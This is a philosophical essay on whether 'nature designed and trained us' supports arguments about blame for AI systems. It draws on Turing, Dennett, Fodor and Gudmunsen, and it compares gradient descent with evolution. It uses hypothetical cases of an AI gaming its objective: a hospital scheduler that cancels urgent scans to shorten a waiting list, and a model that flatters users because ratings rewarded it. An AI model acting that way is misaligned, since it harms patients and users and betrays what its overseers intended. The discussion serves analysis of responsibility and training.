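# Did nature design and train us? The analogy between making neural networks and the development of nervous systems

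## The comparison and the arguments built on it

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the program's general form, then run an automatic procedure, called training, that sets the weights. Training looks something like learning, and the network looks a little like a web of nerve cells. People have therefore long compared making such a system with making a human being, and some now use the comparison in arguments about blame.

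Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to manage its appointments, and the system cancels several urgent scans because its makers scored it on shortening the waiting list. A patient is harmed. One person says there is no point in being angry with the software, since its makers designed and trained it to act that way. Another answers that nature designed and trained every person, and people still get blamed for what they do. It is unclear what the second speaker is arguing. They might mean that an AI system can be responsible for its conduct, or that its makers are no more to blame than nature is.

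### How a language model and a nervous system come to be

To build a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, engineers first choose an architecture, which specifies how many layers of simple computing units the model has, how the units connect and what calculation each performs. The weights start at random values, so the model at first produces gibberish. The engineers also choose the data, usually an enormous collection of text, and an objective, which is the score that training is meant to improve.

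For a language model the usual objective is to predict the next word (strictly the next "token", a word or a piece of one). The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Its error, or loss, at that step is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that really came next. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20 after "The capital of France is", the loss is about 1.61. If it gives 0.25, the loss falls to about 1.39. Gradient descent, the usual training method, works out for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

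new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The computer updates all the weights together, on batch after batch of text. Nobody picks their final values or writes a rule about France.

To turn a model that predicts text well into an assistant, its makers train it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the makers adjust the language model until its answers get higher predicted ratings. Some makers also train on written principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a list of these in 2023 that drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a much longer successor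 to that list, describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have, and claims that the text directly shapes what Claude does.

Several processes produce a human nervous system, and no single one corresponds to all this. Natural selection, in which heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common in a population, shaped the human genome over a very long time. The genome does not specify the connections of each nerve cell. In the womb, cells divide, migrate and send out fibres that follow chemical signals. The unfinished network also produces its own activity, which helps to refine its connections before the eyes have seen anything. After birth, experience strengthens some connections and weakens others. Parents and teachers reward, correct and explain. At some age the growing person also begins to shape their own development, by choosing company, dropping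 habits and regretting things.

So "training" has at least two candidates on the human side. Selection works across generations and changes no individual. Learning works within one life.

### Turing's child machine

The English mathematician Alan Turing worked out the comparison in some detail in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He had been thinking about it for a while. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* treats the 1950 paper as the successor to a 1947 talk and a 1948 report, neither of which was published in his lifetime.

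In the paper, Turing asks whether a machine can think, and one of the objections he considers comes from Ada Lovelace. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do and could originate nothing. One of Turing's replies is that the same doubt applies to people, since nobody can be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". The second speaker in the hospital case replies in the same way, but about guilt rather than originality.

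Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to do well at the imitation game, his test in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he proposed programming only the initial state and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that there would not be much to program.

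The first such "child machine" would probably be a poor one, so the experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He gave two reasons for expecting the experimenter to be quicker than evolution. The experimenter can use intelligence to judge a machine without waiting for the slow test of survival. The experimenter also doesn't have to rely on random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

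Turing treated this difference as a gain in speed, which was all he needed for his argument. Anyone who uses the comparison to argue about blame has to reconsider the difference, because someone judges the machine's results, looks for causes and chooses the remedy, and no one has that role in the human case.

Turing's account of teaching a machine also resembles current practice. A punishment signal should make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal should make them more likely. He noted that neither definition assumes the machine has feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. Because rewards and punishments alone carry very little information, he also wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language. AI developers now use both ratings and written principles.

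Gradient descent is harder to place in Turing's scheme. Engineers who revise an architecture are doing what his experimenter does. Gradient descent changes a single machine, as education does, but it starts from random numbers, so it also has to supply whatever a baby is born with. Turing himself did not strictly separate evolution from education. A few pages after comparing evolution with redesigning the pupil, near the end of the paper, he describes learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher and adds that the "analogous process of evolution" also searches at random, in a passage Copeland quotes.

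Turing also made a remark that bears on blame. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, but can still predict to some extent what it will do.

### Three arguments

Turing drew no conclusion about who should be held responsible for a machine's conduct. Three current arguments have conclusions about this, and they are easy to confuse because each can begin with the sentence "it was designed and trained, like us". The parity argument is as follows.

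1. People did not choose the genes, the upbringing or the surroundings that formed them.
2. People are nevertheless morally responsible for much of what they do.
3. So an agent can be responsible although it did not choose what formed it.
4. Design and training are things that formed an AI system and that it did not choose.
5. So the fact that others designed and trained an AI system does not by itself stop it from being responsible.

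The words "by itself" matter because the argument removes one objection to holding an AI system responsible but gives no positive reason for doing so. The hospital's software may still fail to qualify as responsible simply because it does not understand what a cancelled scan means for a patient. The step from 3 and 4 to 5 also assumes that engineering is one more unchosen influence, which Hakli and Mäkelä deny in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016).

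The excuse argument is about the makers.

1. Nature formed human beings, including the dispositions from which their wrongs come.
2. Nobody should blame nature for what human beings do.
3. The makers of an AI system stand to it as nature stands to human beings.
4. So nobody should blame the makers for what the AI system does.

The makers-only argument reaches the opposite verdict on them.

1. What an AI system does comes from its design and training.
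2. Its makers chose the design and carried out the training.
3. When an agent's conduct comes from what others chose for it, all the blame belongs to those others.
4. So all the blame for what an AI system does belongs to its makers.

Each argument rests on the premise that an agent's conduct can be traced back through a process the agent did not choose. The arguments differ on where the tracing should stop. On the parity argument, having such a history does not excuse the agent. On the makers-only argument, the blame falls on the people found further back in that history, and not on the agent. On the excuse argument, the history leads to the same people, but they count as a force of nature. If somebody deserves blame for the cancelled scans, the last two arguments cannot both be sound.

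The parity argument also challenges the third premise of the makers-only argument. If formation from outside were enough to clear an agent of responsibility, it would clear human beings too. A defender of the premise will answer that it covers only what *others chose*, and that nobody chose the human genome. That is a fair answer, but it gives up the comparison with nature on the question of responsibility, where the comparison was supposed to matter.

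The parity and excuse arguments do not contradict each other, which may be why people move from one to the other. This move assumes that blame is a fixed sum, so that any blame given to the AI system reduces its makers' share. Blame among human beings does not work like that. A driving instructor who teaches pupils to jump red lights and a pupil who jumps one may both deserve plenty of blame. Someone who accepts the excuse argument but doubts that the hospital's software can be responsible for anything is left with an injured patient and nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

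What developers publish about their methods does not settle the matter, because different parts of it suit different arguments. Anthropic's claim that a written statement of intentions directly shapes its model's behaviour suits the makers-only argument. But when Anthropic announced the document, it also conceded that training is difficult and that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it, which a defender of the excuse argument will cite. The two statements are consistent because they describe influence without full control, which is roughly the position of Turing's teacher. A commentator for the legal-affairs site Lawfare described the same document both as a matter of "moral formation" and as something like the "character bible" that screenwriters compile. These descriptions have different implications for responsibility, because children who have had a moral formation grow up to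 answer for themselves, but nobody holds a fictional character to account for what its writers made it do.

### Causing harm, deserving blame and being liable

"Responsible" can mean that something caused a harm, that someone deserves blame for it, or that someone is legally liable for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates the first two with a pair of cases. A young child can cause an outcome without having the general powers and capacities that moral responsibility requires. An adult who has them can flip a switch and set off an explosion with no reason to expect one. The adult caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that the adult is to blame for it. So blameworthiness requires more than causing an outcome. The agent must also have those capacities and, usually, have been in a position to know better.

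Legal liability does not always require blame either. Under strict liability, a court can hold a person liable without finding fault, and the legal philosopher John Gardner points out that such rules apply to many people whose actions are morally blameless. The law may also have its own notion of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* includes among its basic questions whether causation in court is the same as causation in science or everyday life.

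In the hospital case, the software's output and the makers' decision to score the software on the length of the waiting list both caused the cancellations. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on further questions, such as whether the makers could have foreseen that a system scored on keeping the list short would drop patients from it, and whether anyone at the hospital was checking. A court might order the makers to pay compensation whatever the answers are, so the excuse argument, even if sound, would not release them from paying. Such an order would not prove the makers-only argument either, because it need not rest on a finding about who deserves blame.

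The opening exchange is only about causes. "Its makers trained it to do that" explains where the behaviour came from, and "nature trained you" gives the same sort of explanation for a person. The comparison supports a verdict only if it also applies to blame.

### When an analogy supports its conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy. Two things are alike in certain known respects, and the first has some further feature, so the second has that feature too, or a similar one. Good and bad analogies both fit this form, and we cannot tell them apart by counting resemblances.

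An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows why. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans and the relation "is congruent with" among line segments are both reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too, because this logical resemblance has nothing to do with why swans flock.

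Paul Bartha, another philosopher, turns this into two conditions. In the familiar case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature that the argument carries over to the new case. The new case must also have everything that connection depends on.

The law on defective products illustrates both. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer owed her a duty of care because the harm was foreseeable and she had no chance to inspect the contents. By analogy, a later court held an engineering firm liable when its negligent repair brought down a lift. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A lift is more like a crane than a bottle of ginger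 beer, but the relevant similarity between the lift and the bottle was that the people harmed had no chance to inspect them.

By this standard, a long list of resemblances between brains and neural networks does little to support any of the three arguments until someone connects those resemblances with blame. The arguments also compare different pairs. The parity argument compares a person with an AI system, while the excuse argument compares nature with a company. Evidence that networks learn as brains do might bear on the first comparison, but it has almost no bearing on the second, which depends on why nobody blames nature. If the reason is that evolution is a force and not an agent, as Gudmunsen (2023) puts it in *Artificial Moral Agency*, then the excuse argument fails Bartha's second condition, because a company is made up of agents. The parity argument needs less support because it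 draws only the weak conclusion that one objection fails.

The same comparison can be sound for one purpose and useless for another, because the purpose determines which differences matter. Prediction is the clearest case. Natural selection favoured a taste for sugar where sugar was scarce, and the taste persists where sugar is plentiful. Similarly, a model that earned high ratings by pleasing its raters may go on flattering users even when flattery harms them. This prediction relies on a feature the two cases plausibly share, which is that a process that favours whatever scores well under one set of conditions can produce habits that work badly under another. The prediction doesn't depend on whether anyone directed the process.

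It matters a great deal for blame, because a person in charge might have foreseen the flattery and changed the ratings. Conversely, an AI system could work so unlike a brain that psychology was no guide to its behaviour. If it still understood what it was doing to the hospital's patients and could have acted otherwise for their sake, the comparison's uselessness for prediction would be no reason to excuse it.

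## Whether nature designs anything

People who say that nature designed us don't usually believe that anybody planned the human liver. But they would agree that the liver is for something, that it can work badly, and that a surgeon needs to know what its parts do as well as what they are made of. We talk about radios in the same way. So "design" could mean having a function, which livers and radios share, or having been planned by someone, which is true only of radios.

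### Two senses of design

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) describes them as follows. Someone who takes the physical stance works from a thing's physical state and the laws of nature, which is always possible in principle but far too slow for anything as complicated as a smartphone. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing's parts have functions and perform them. This lets people predict that turning a knob will make a radio louder without knowing any electronics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works for people and for chess computers.

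For Dennett, the choice between stances is practical. A thing counts as designed if the design stance predicts its behaviour accurately, and nobody has to establish beforehand that it had a designer.

Vermaas and colleagues noticed that Dennett used "design" in two ways. Sometimes he ignored the designer, so that an old flat-iron holding a door open is a doorstop whatever its manufacturer intended. At other times he relied on there being one, as when he described predicting a chess computer from knowledge of how it was designed. They therefore split the design stance in two. In the teleological design stance, the person making the prediction treats the thing as having a purpose and functional parts, and assigns those functions in light of their own goals. In the intentional designer stance, that person assumes that another rational agent assigned the functions.

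Their example of the teleological stance is an explosion in a gas tank. An engineer who investigates may find that a sparking light switch functioned as the detonator. The explanation is correct and useful, but it doesn't imply that anyone installed the switch to blow up the tank. By contrast, we assume that a doorbell buzzes because somebody wanted visitors to be able to announce themselves.

The two stances can give different answers about the same object. Some Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and would work as batteries. If we consider only what they do well, we may conclude that their purpose was to generate electricity. A rival hypothesis is that they held sacred scrolls, and that their makers believed the metals protected the scrolls from divine terror. Archaeologists could reach that hypothesis only by asking what the makers believed. We can ask this about a frog only if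 it had a maker with beliefs.

Gudmunsen builds on this split. On his definition, an agent performs an act of design when it intentionally modifies or creates a physical material so that the resulting system has a function. You design a backscratcher if you attach a rough sponge to the end of a stick, but not if you just pick up the stick and scratch your back with it, because then you haven't changed it. The function can be very broad, such as conducting heat, and an act of design can fail, as when a bridge cannot bear its load. But the definition requires an agent, and Gudmunsen counts evolution as a force, so on his definition evolution has never designed anything.

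He accepts that, in the teleological sense, a frog's tongue is long because its function is to catch flies, and that the tides function to clear a beach of rubbish. Almost anything has a design in this sense, so the claim that nature designed us is a poor basis for an argument if it means no more than this.

### The case for nature as a designer

A defender of nature's designs should say that the tide is a bad example, because it would come in whether or not it cleared the beach of rubbish. Frogs, by contrast, have long tongues because earlier frogs with longer tongues caught more flies and left more offspring.

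In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright based an account of function on this difference. Roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, later tied biological functions to a history of selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is its function. Philosophers call functions of this kind selected effects.

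Selected effects give teleological design a firmer basis than an observer's goals do. On this account, the frog's tongue was for catching flies before biologists existed. The account also makes sense of malfunction. A heart that has stopped pumping is still *for* pumping, because ancestral hearts were selected for it.

Malfunction had been a problem for Dennett. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that a radio is broken only relative to what its designers or users want from it. If the same is true of a diseased heart, then biology needs somebody's intentions after all, and if it isn't, then hearts and radios don't have design in the same sense. Vermaas and colleagues admit that splitting the design stance does not solve this problem. A defender of selected effects can accept that the two cases differ, and say that a heart is defective relative to its history and a radio relative to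 somebody's wishes. This reply seems right, but it gives up part of what comparing nature to an engineer was meant to show.

Millikan has a further reason for caring about history. If we knew that an organism had come to behave perfectly rationally by accident, we would be foolish to expect the good behaviour to continue. We can expect it to continue when the organism has a history of design for rationality, and for Millikan natural selection can supply that history just as a human designer can.

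Dennett went further than any of this requires, holding that we can take the intentional stance towards natural selection itself and discover how "Mother Nature" designed organisms. Biologists often work like engineers who take apart a rival's product to find out why each part is there. Dennett described this reverse engineering as recovering the original engineers' reasons, and in biology he attributed those reasons to Mother Nature. Vermaas and colleagues point out that he could do without her, because it would be enough to assume that organisms have functions. But she is hard to dismiss on Dennett's own terms, because a stance needs only successful prediction to justify it, and biologists do make successful predictions by asking what a clever engineer would have done.

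Matthew Ratcliffe, a critic of Dennett, thinks Dennett can't do without Mother Nature, because nobody can see nature as designed without first imagining a designer. If he is right, biologists' talk of function is a metaphor from human affairs. The selected-effects account of function is the best attempt to show that it isn't, since its explanation of the frogs refers only to tongues, flies and numbers of offspring.

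### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that this attempt fails. In *Against Darwinism*, he distinguishes selecting a thing from selecting *for* one of its properties. Suppose that the flies in a certain pond are the only small black dots that go past. Frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at black dots will then eat the same meals and leave the same number of offspring, so if selection favours one kind of frog, it also favours the other. To say that the frogs' behaviour was selected *for* catching flies is a stronger claim, about what would have happened if some of the dots had not been flies, for example if most had been air-gun pellets. Fodor asks what in natural selection could make such a claim true.

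A human breeder's intentions settle what she is selecting for. Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell on market day. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, but Granny is selecting for price and not for roots, which she may know nothing about. Her intentions also settle what she would do if short-rooted zinnias began to sell better. Natural selection has no intentions. Mother Nature's intentions could settle what is selected for, but she is a fiction. Fodor points out that nobody explains falling objects by a "Granny Gravity" who prefers one rate of acceleration. When the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that natural selection cares only about the fate of things that replicate, Fodor answers that it cares about nothing and "just happens".

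A law of nature, rather than a mind, might settle what a trait was selected for, if creatures with one trait always beat creatures with another. Fodor doubts that there are any such laws. Being green helps an animal hide only if its background is green, and camouflage that hides it from predators may also hide it from mates. Being large makes it harder to run away, and being small doesn't help if the predators are big. Fodor concludes that without a mind or a law to settle it, there is no fact about what a trait was selected for. In that case, selected effects are no firmer a basis for attributing functions than the observer's goals, and there is no more reason to attribute a function to the frog's tongue than to the tide.

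The weak point is the assumption that only a mind or a general law could determine which of two linked traits is selected for. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, described a sorting machine that seems to need neither. The machine has round holes, and someone pours in a mixture of round and square pebbles in which all the round ones happen to be red. Only red pebbles come out, but the machine sorts for shape, because a round green pebble would have gone through too.

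Fodor discusses this case in a note and agrees about the machine. He says the matter is settled there by the machine's mechanics, not by laws of selection. He adds that competition is central to natural selection, whereas the machine would work the same way with a single pebble. These differences don't seem to be enough, because frogs have mechanisms too. A frog can digest a fly but not a pellet, even if it is the only frog in the pond. Competition helps to decide how many offspring a well-fed frog leaves, but digestion explains why catching flies fed it. Fodor accepts that biologists can explain after the event why one population did better than another, and an explanation of that kind may be all we need for the function of a tongue.

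The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes a similar point in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*. He takes Darwin's "select for" to mean only that a trait enhances reproductive success in a given environment. When two heritable traits are inherited together, a breeder can deliberately choose one and ignore the other. Reproductive success can likewise depend on only one of them, without anybody choosing.

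Fodor's argument works better against his original target, the attempt to explain beliefs and desires by natural selection. Facts about digestion may show that the frog's tongue was selected for getting food, but not whether the frog is *aiming* at food, at flies or at black dots, because in a pond where these coincide the frog does equally well whichever it is. So selection might give an organ a function without determining what the animal wants. Anyone who says that nature designed our aims as well as our organs has this further problem to solve.

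None of this supports an intentional designer. Fodor says natural selection has no agent behind it, and Harnad says it doesn't need one. If the replies to Fodor are good, as they seem to be for organs, humans have teleological design, with functions fixed by their history. Unless a god made us, we have no intentional design.

### Grown or designed

The same question about AI looks easier, since companies make AI systems. Gudmunsen holds that every artificial system, including one that learns, must be designed. Even a machine that matched a human in every function would be designed, because its makers would have arranged its materials so that it did.

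Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, say that AI systems are grown, not crafted. This seems to contradict Gudmunsen outright, and some people move quickly from it to the question of blame. One question on the page for Clearer Thinking's podcast interview with Soares, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), is what the difference between "grown" and "crafted" means for accountability.

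Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the contrast in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as their example of a crafted system. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, and they would not have included a part whose purpose they didn't know. The engineers of a language model also write code that they can read and explain. But as *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the same website, explains, that code is the machinery for adjusting the model's numbers, not the AI itself, and the result is "not something an engineer chose with purpose".

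In one of their examples, from 2024, many language models gave 9.11 as a larger number than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked at which parts of a small model were most active when it made this mistake. Some of the strongest activity was in places that had previously responded to dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the activity connected with dates and verses, the model got the answer right. Presumably nobody had decided that the model should treat decimals like Bible verses. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that a similar fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

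People who build and study these systems describe them similarly. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares the work of Anthropic, the company he runs, to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, but not the plant's exact shape. Developers likewise set the training conditions, and the model's internal mechanisms emerge from them. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg says you can water a tomato plant and weed around it and still have no idea how it works.

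The gardening comparison still includes a gardener. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, notes that plants grow, but people also grow plants. The metaphor is therefore compatible with people having created the model, while conveying that they lack the control we expect engineers to have. Trott prefers not to use it. He writes that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but don't always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them. A commenter in the online discussion *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* counts trained models as engineered, but similarly divides engineered objects by how easily their behaviour can be explained. The behaviour of bridges and planes is straightforward to explain, while that of trained models, cultivated plant varieties and most pharmaceutical drugs is not.

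The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are talking about different things. Engineers design the training process in the full, intentional sense. They also design the architecture, but mostly not the mechanism that training produces within it. The model's behaviour is harder to classify. Developers may want a certain behaviour, train the model until they get it, and never learn how the network produces it. By Gudmunsen's definition, a grower who breeds sweeter tomatoes has designed the sweetness, even if she knows no chemistry.

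Gudmunsen's argument establishes that an AI system as a whole has intentional designers, but not that they intended any particular thing the system does. Yudkowsky and Soares establish that nobody chose the mechanism, but people could still have designed some of the behaviour.

Fodor's zinnias help explain behaviour that nobody intended. Granny selected the flowers for price and got their roots as well. Developers may want helpful answers, but if the raters also reward flattery, training will produce flattery too. Gradient descent has no intentions, just as natural selection has none, so what the developers hoped for makes no difference. The flattery then has a function in the selected-effects sense, because the model flatters people as a result of flattery having raised its score. Unlike the case of the frog's tongue, this one also involved people with a purpose, but flattery was not part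 of that purpose.

### Six test cases

The table covers both kinds of design. For teleological design it uses the stricter test, which requires that a feature be there because of what it did. Natural selection can meet this test, and so can a deliberate choice if the feature is there because of its expected effect.

| Case | Teleological design? | Intentional design? |
|---|---|---|
| A frog's tongue | Yes. It is long because long tongues caught flies. | No. No agent made or altered it for that purpose. |
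| A zygote with one gene edited against cancer | Yes. The gene is there to resist cancer, and the organs have their evolved functions. | Yes for the resistance, no for the person. |
| A dog breed | Yes. A sheepdog's habits are there because they helped with herding. | Yes for the traits that breeders wanted, no for those that came along with them. |
| A robot produced by an evolutionary algorithm | Yes. Its features are there because they raised its score. | Yes for the task that the engineers set, no for a solution they did not foresee. |
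| A language model's intended helpfulness | Yes. Training made it more likely because it raised the score. | Yes, although nobody designed the mechanism. |
| The same model's unintended flattery | Yes, if training made it more likely because it raised the score. | No. |

Gudmunsen would object to the row on the zygote. He imagines a scientist who alters one gene and announces, "I have designed this human to be cancer resistant!", and he denies that this would be true. He thinks an intended function has to explain much of how a thing behaves, and resistance to cancer explains very little of what a person does. That is a sensible reason to deny that the scientist designed the *person*. But the scientist altered the gene in order to produce the resistance, so it seems odd to say that nobody designed the resistance. It is simpler to ask which features of a thing somebody designed than to give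 one verdict on the whole thing.

Gudmunsen does think that people designed dogs through a long process of selective breeding, though he calls this a borderline case. Breeders pick parents from whatever variation turns up. They can get a dog that herds sheep but also has bad hips they didn't want, much as Granny got her roots.

An evolutionary algorithm generates many candidate designs, scores them, copies the best with random changes and repeats the process. Suppose engineers want a walking robot and score simulated robots on how far they travel in ten seconds. The algorithm might produce very tall robots that fall over, since a tall robot covers a lot of ground as it falls. The engineers intended to design a walker and failed, like the builders of the bridge that cannot bear its load. But the robots' height still has a selected function, which is to cover distance by falling. Gudmunsen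 counts an evolutionary method as one way of designing an agent, although he thinks it may leave the agent more responsible for its actions than ordinary engineering would.

Gudmunsen also says that making an artificial system gives it its only function. Flattery is a problem for this claim, because if selected effects are real functions, training can give a model functions that its makers never had in mind and would remove if they could. Gudmunsen could reply that he means only functions that somebody intended. That would protect his claim that every artificial system is designed, but the claim would then have no bearing on the flattery.

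The last answer in the table could also change even if the model stayed the same. Suppose the developers discover the flattery, find that it keeps customers coming back, and deliberately preserve it in the next version. That version might flatter people in the same way, through the same mechanism, but now somebody has designed it to do so. We could not tell the two versions apart in this respect by examining their weights, and would have to find out what the developers knew and wanted.

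The same goes for the hospital's appointment system, which its makers designed to shorten the waiting list. The system came to cancel scans because doing so shortened the list, so cancelling scans has a selected function too. But unless the makers wanted the cancellations, they did not design the system to cancel scans.

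## Whether nature trains anything

If nature trained us too, some natural process must have done for people what the training run did for the hospital's appointment system. The two candidates are natural selection and learning within a lifetime, and people who work on AI disagree about which is the better match.

### Three ways to match them

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman thinks it is a mistake to compare training with human learning. Developers train a language model on several orders of magnitude more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a person can pick up a new skill from an explanation or a few examples. Training also ends, and developers then run the finished model, but people keep learning. Training a network on one skill can also ruin its performance on another, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting, whereas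 human skills only fade.

Buckman finds these differences much less puzzling if gradient descent corresponds to human evolution. Evolution also needed a huge amount of experience and absorbed it slowly. It could forget too, since, as one of his readers noted, our ancestors lost the ability to breathe underwater. A human lifetime then corresponds to running the model. A model given instructions and a few worked examples in its prompt can often do a new task straight away, without any change to its weights. Buckman matches this ability, called in-context learning, with human learning.

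He doesn't claim that the match is perfect. Language models contain more adjustable numbers, called weights, than human DNA could hold, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. He suggests that training may put more into the weights than evolution put into our genes.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee, takes a similar view in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He calls pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, "crappy evolution", because it produces a starting point with a lot of built-in knowledge and ability. Patel objected that evolution gives us a way of finding knowledge, whereas pre-training gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that this was a fair challenge, but said that pre-training both fills the model with facts and builds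 small internal procedures that the model uses to learn in context. He would like to remove some of the facts and keep the procedures.

One of Patel's calculations supports Buckman's case. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens. The version with 70 billion weights can store about 0.07 bits of information per training token. During a conversation, the same model adds about 320 kilobytes to its working memory for every token it reads, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than understanding, but they suggest that a slow process builds the model and a much quicker one runs inside it.

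The second matching starts from Patel's objection. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, matches the human genome with the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning with training, and an adult with the trained model. In his example, engineers write a learning rule and decide what earns a reward, and the program then learns to play Pac-Man. Engineers take the place of evolution in this matching.

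Byrnes was forecasting how people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the range of human abilities. He defines the evolution analogy by three claims: an automatic outer process searches for an inner one; the outer process does most of the design work, so people can't tell how the result works by looking at it; and the inner process is intelligent without further help from the outer one. He argues that AGI will probably not fit all three. Engineers developed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics and then tinkering, not by automatic search. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes thinks this is because automatic search suits programs that are very complicated but quick to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm rests on a few simple principles, but a single test of it can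 occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

Byrnes also points out that people keep learning while they think about a hard question, rather than having children and hoping their descendants will answer it. Without that learning, he says, a person would be like an amnesiac. Learning within a lifetime is therefore like a training run that never finishes. Byrnes concedes that you can call GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a learning algorithm that an automatic search discovered, which is close to Buckman's view, but he doubts that it is the right kind of learning algorithm for AGI. Much of his disagreement with Buckman is about whether in-context learning is enough like human learning. Patel thinks that models seem most intelligent when they notice a mistake halfway through an answer and back up, which all happens in context. But most of what a model learns in context is lost when the conversation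 ends.

The third matching comes from a question on the forum LessWrong, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, in which CuriousApe11 (2023) asked why people compare the two. Natural selection set the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules. AI researchers choose all of these for a network, and gradient descent is one of the learning rules they can choose. On this view, evolution corresponds to the researchers' search, in which they try different designs and keep the ones that learn well. A commenter added that cultural evolution would then correspond to the process that produces the training data.

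Turing's experimenter, who kept redesigning the child machine, is another example. Researchers sometimes automate part of the search, but Byrnes doesn't think this supports the evolution analogy. The search usually adjusts only a few settings, such as the number of layers, in a program that people designed and understand.

| Matching | Natural selection corresponds to | A lifetime corresponds to | What trains a person | Who trains an AI system |
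|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman | Gradient descent | Running the finished model | Natural selection, over many generations | The developers who run gradient descent |
| Byrnes | Nothing automatic, because engineers take its place | Training | The brain's own learning rules, working on whatever the person experiences | The engineers, who also write the code |
| CuriousApe11 | Researchers' search over architectures, starting weights and learning rules | Training | The brain's own learning rules, which natural selection produced | The researchers, who also decide which designs to keep |

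Natural selection is our trainer only on Buckman's matching, and even there it didn't train any particular person, because selection changes populations rather than individuals. On the other two matchings, nature produced a learner and the training came afterwards. Which matching fits best depends partly on how much of a mind exists before learning begins. In his answer to CuriousApe11, Byrnes says evolution mostly designed a way of learning, whereas psychologists such as Steven Pinker give learning within a lifetime a smaller role. He places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Pinker, and thinks this explains some of his disagreements with them.

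### What dies with each generation

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution is a poor guide to AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly improve and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who fear it often point to human history, in which our ancestors' brains changed slowly over a very long time and then civilisation appeared almost at once by evolution's standards.

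Pope attributes that leap to culture, which let people pass on some of their learning. Without culture, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only a slightly different mix of genes passes to the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts twenty years, so one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if culture passes on only a ten-thousandth of that learning, it moves forward about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

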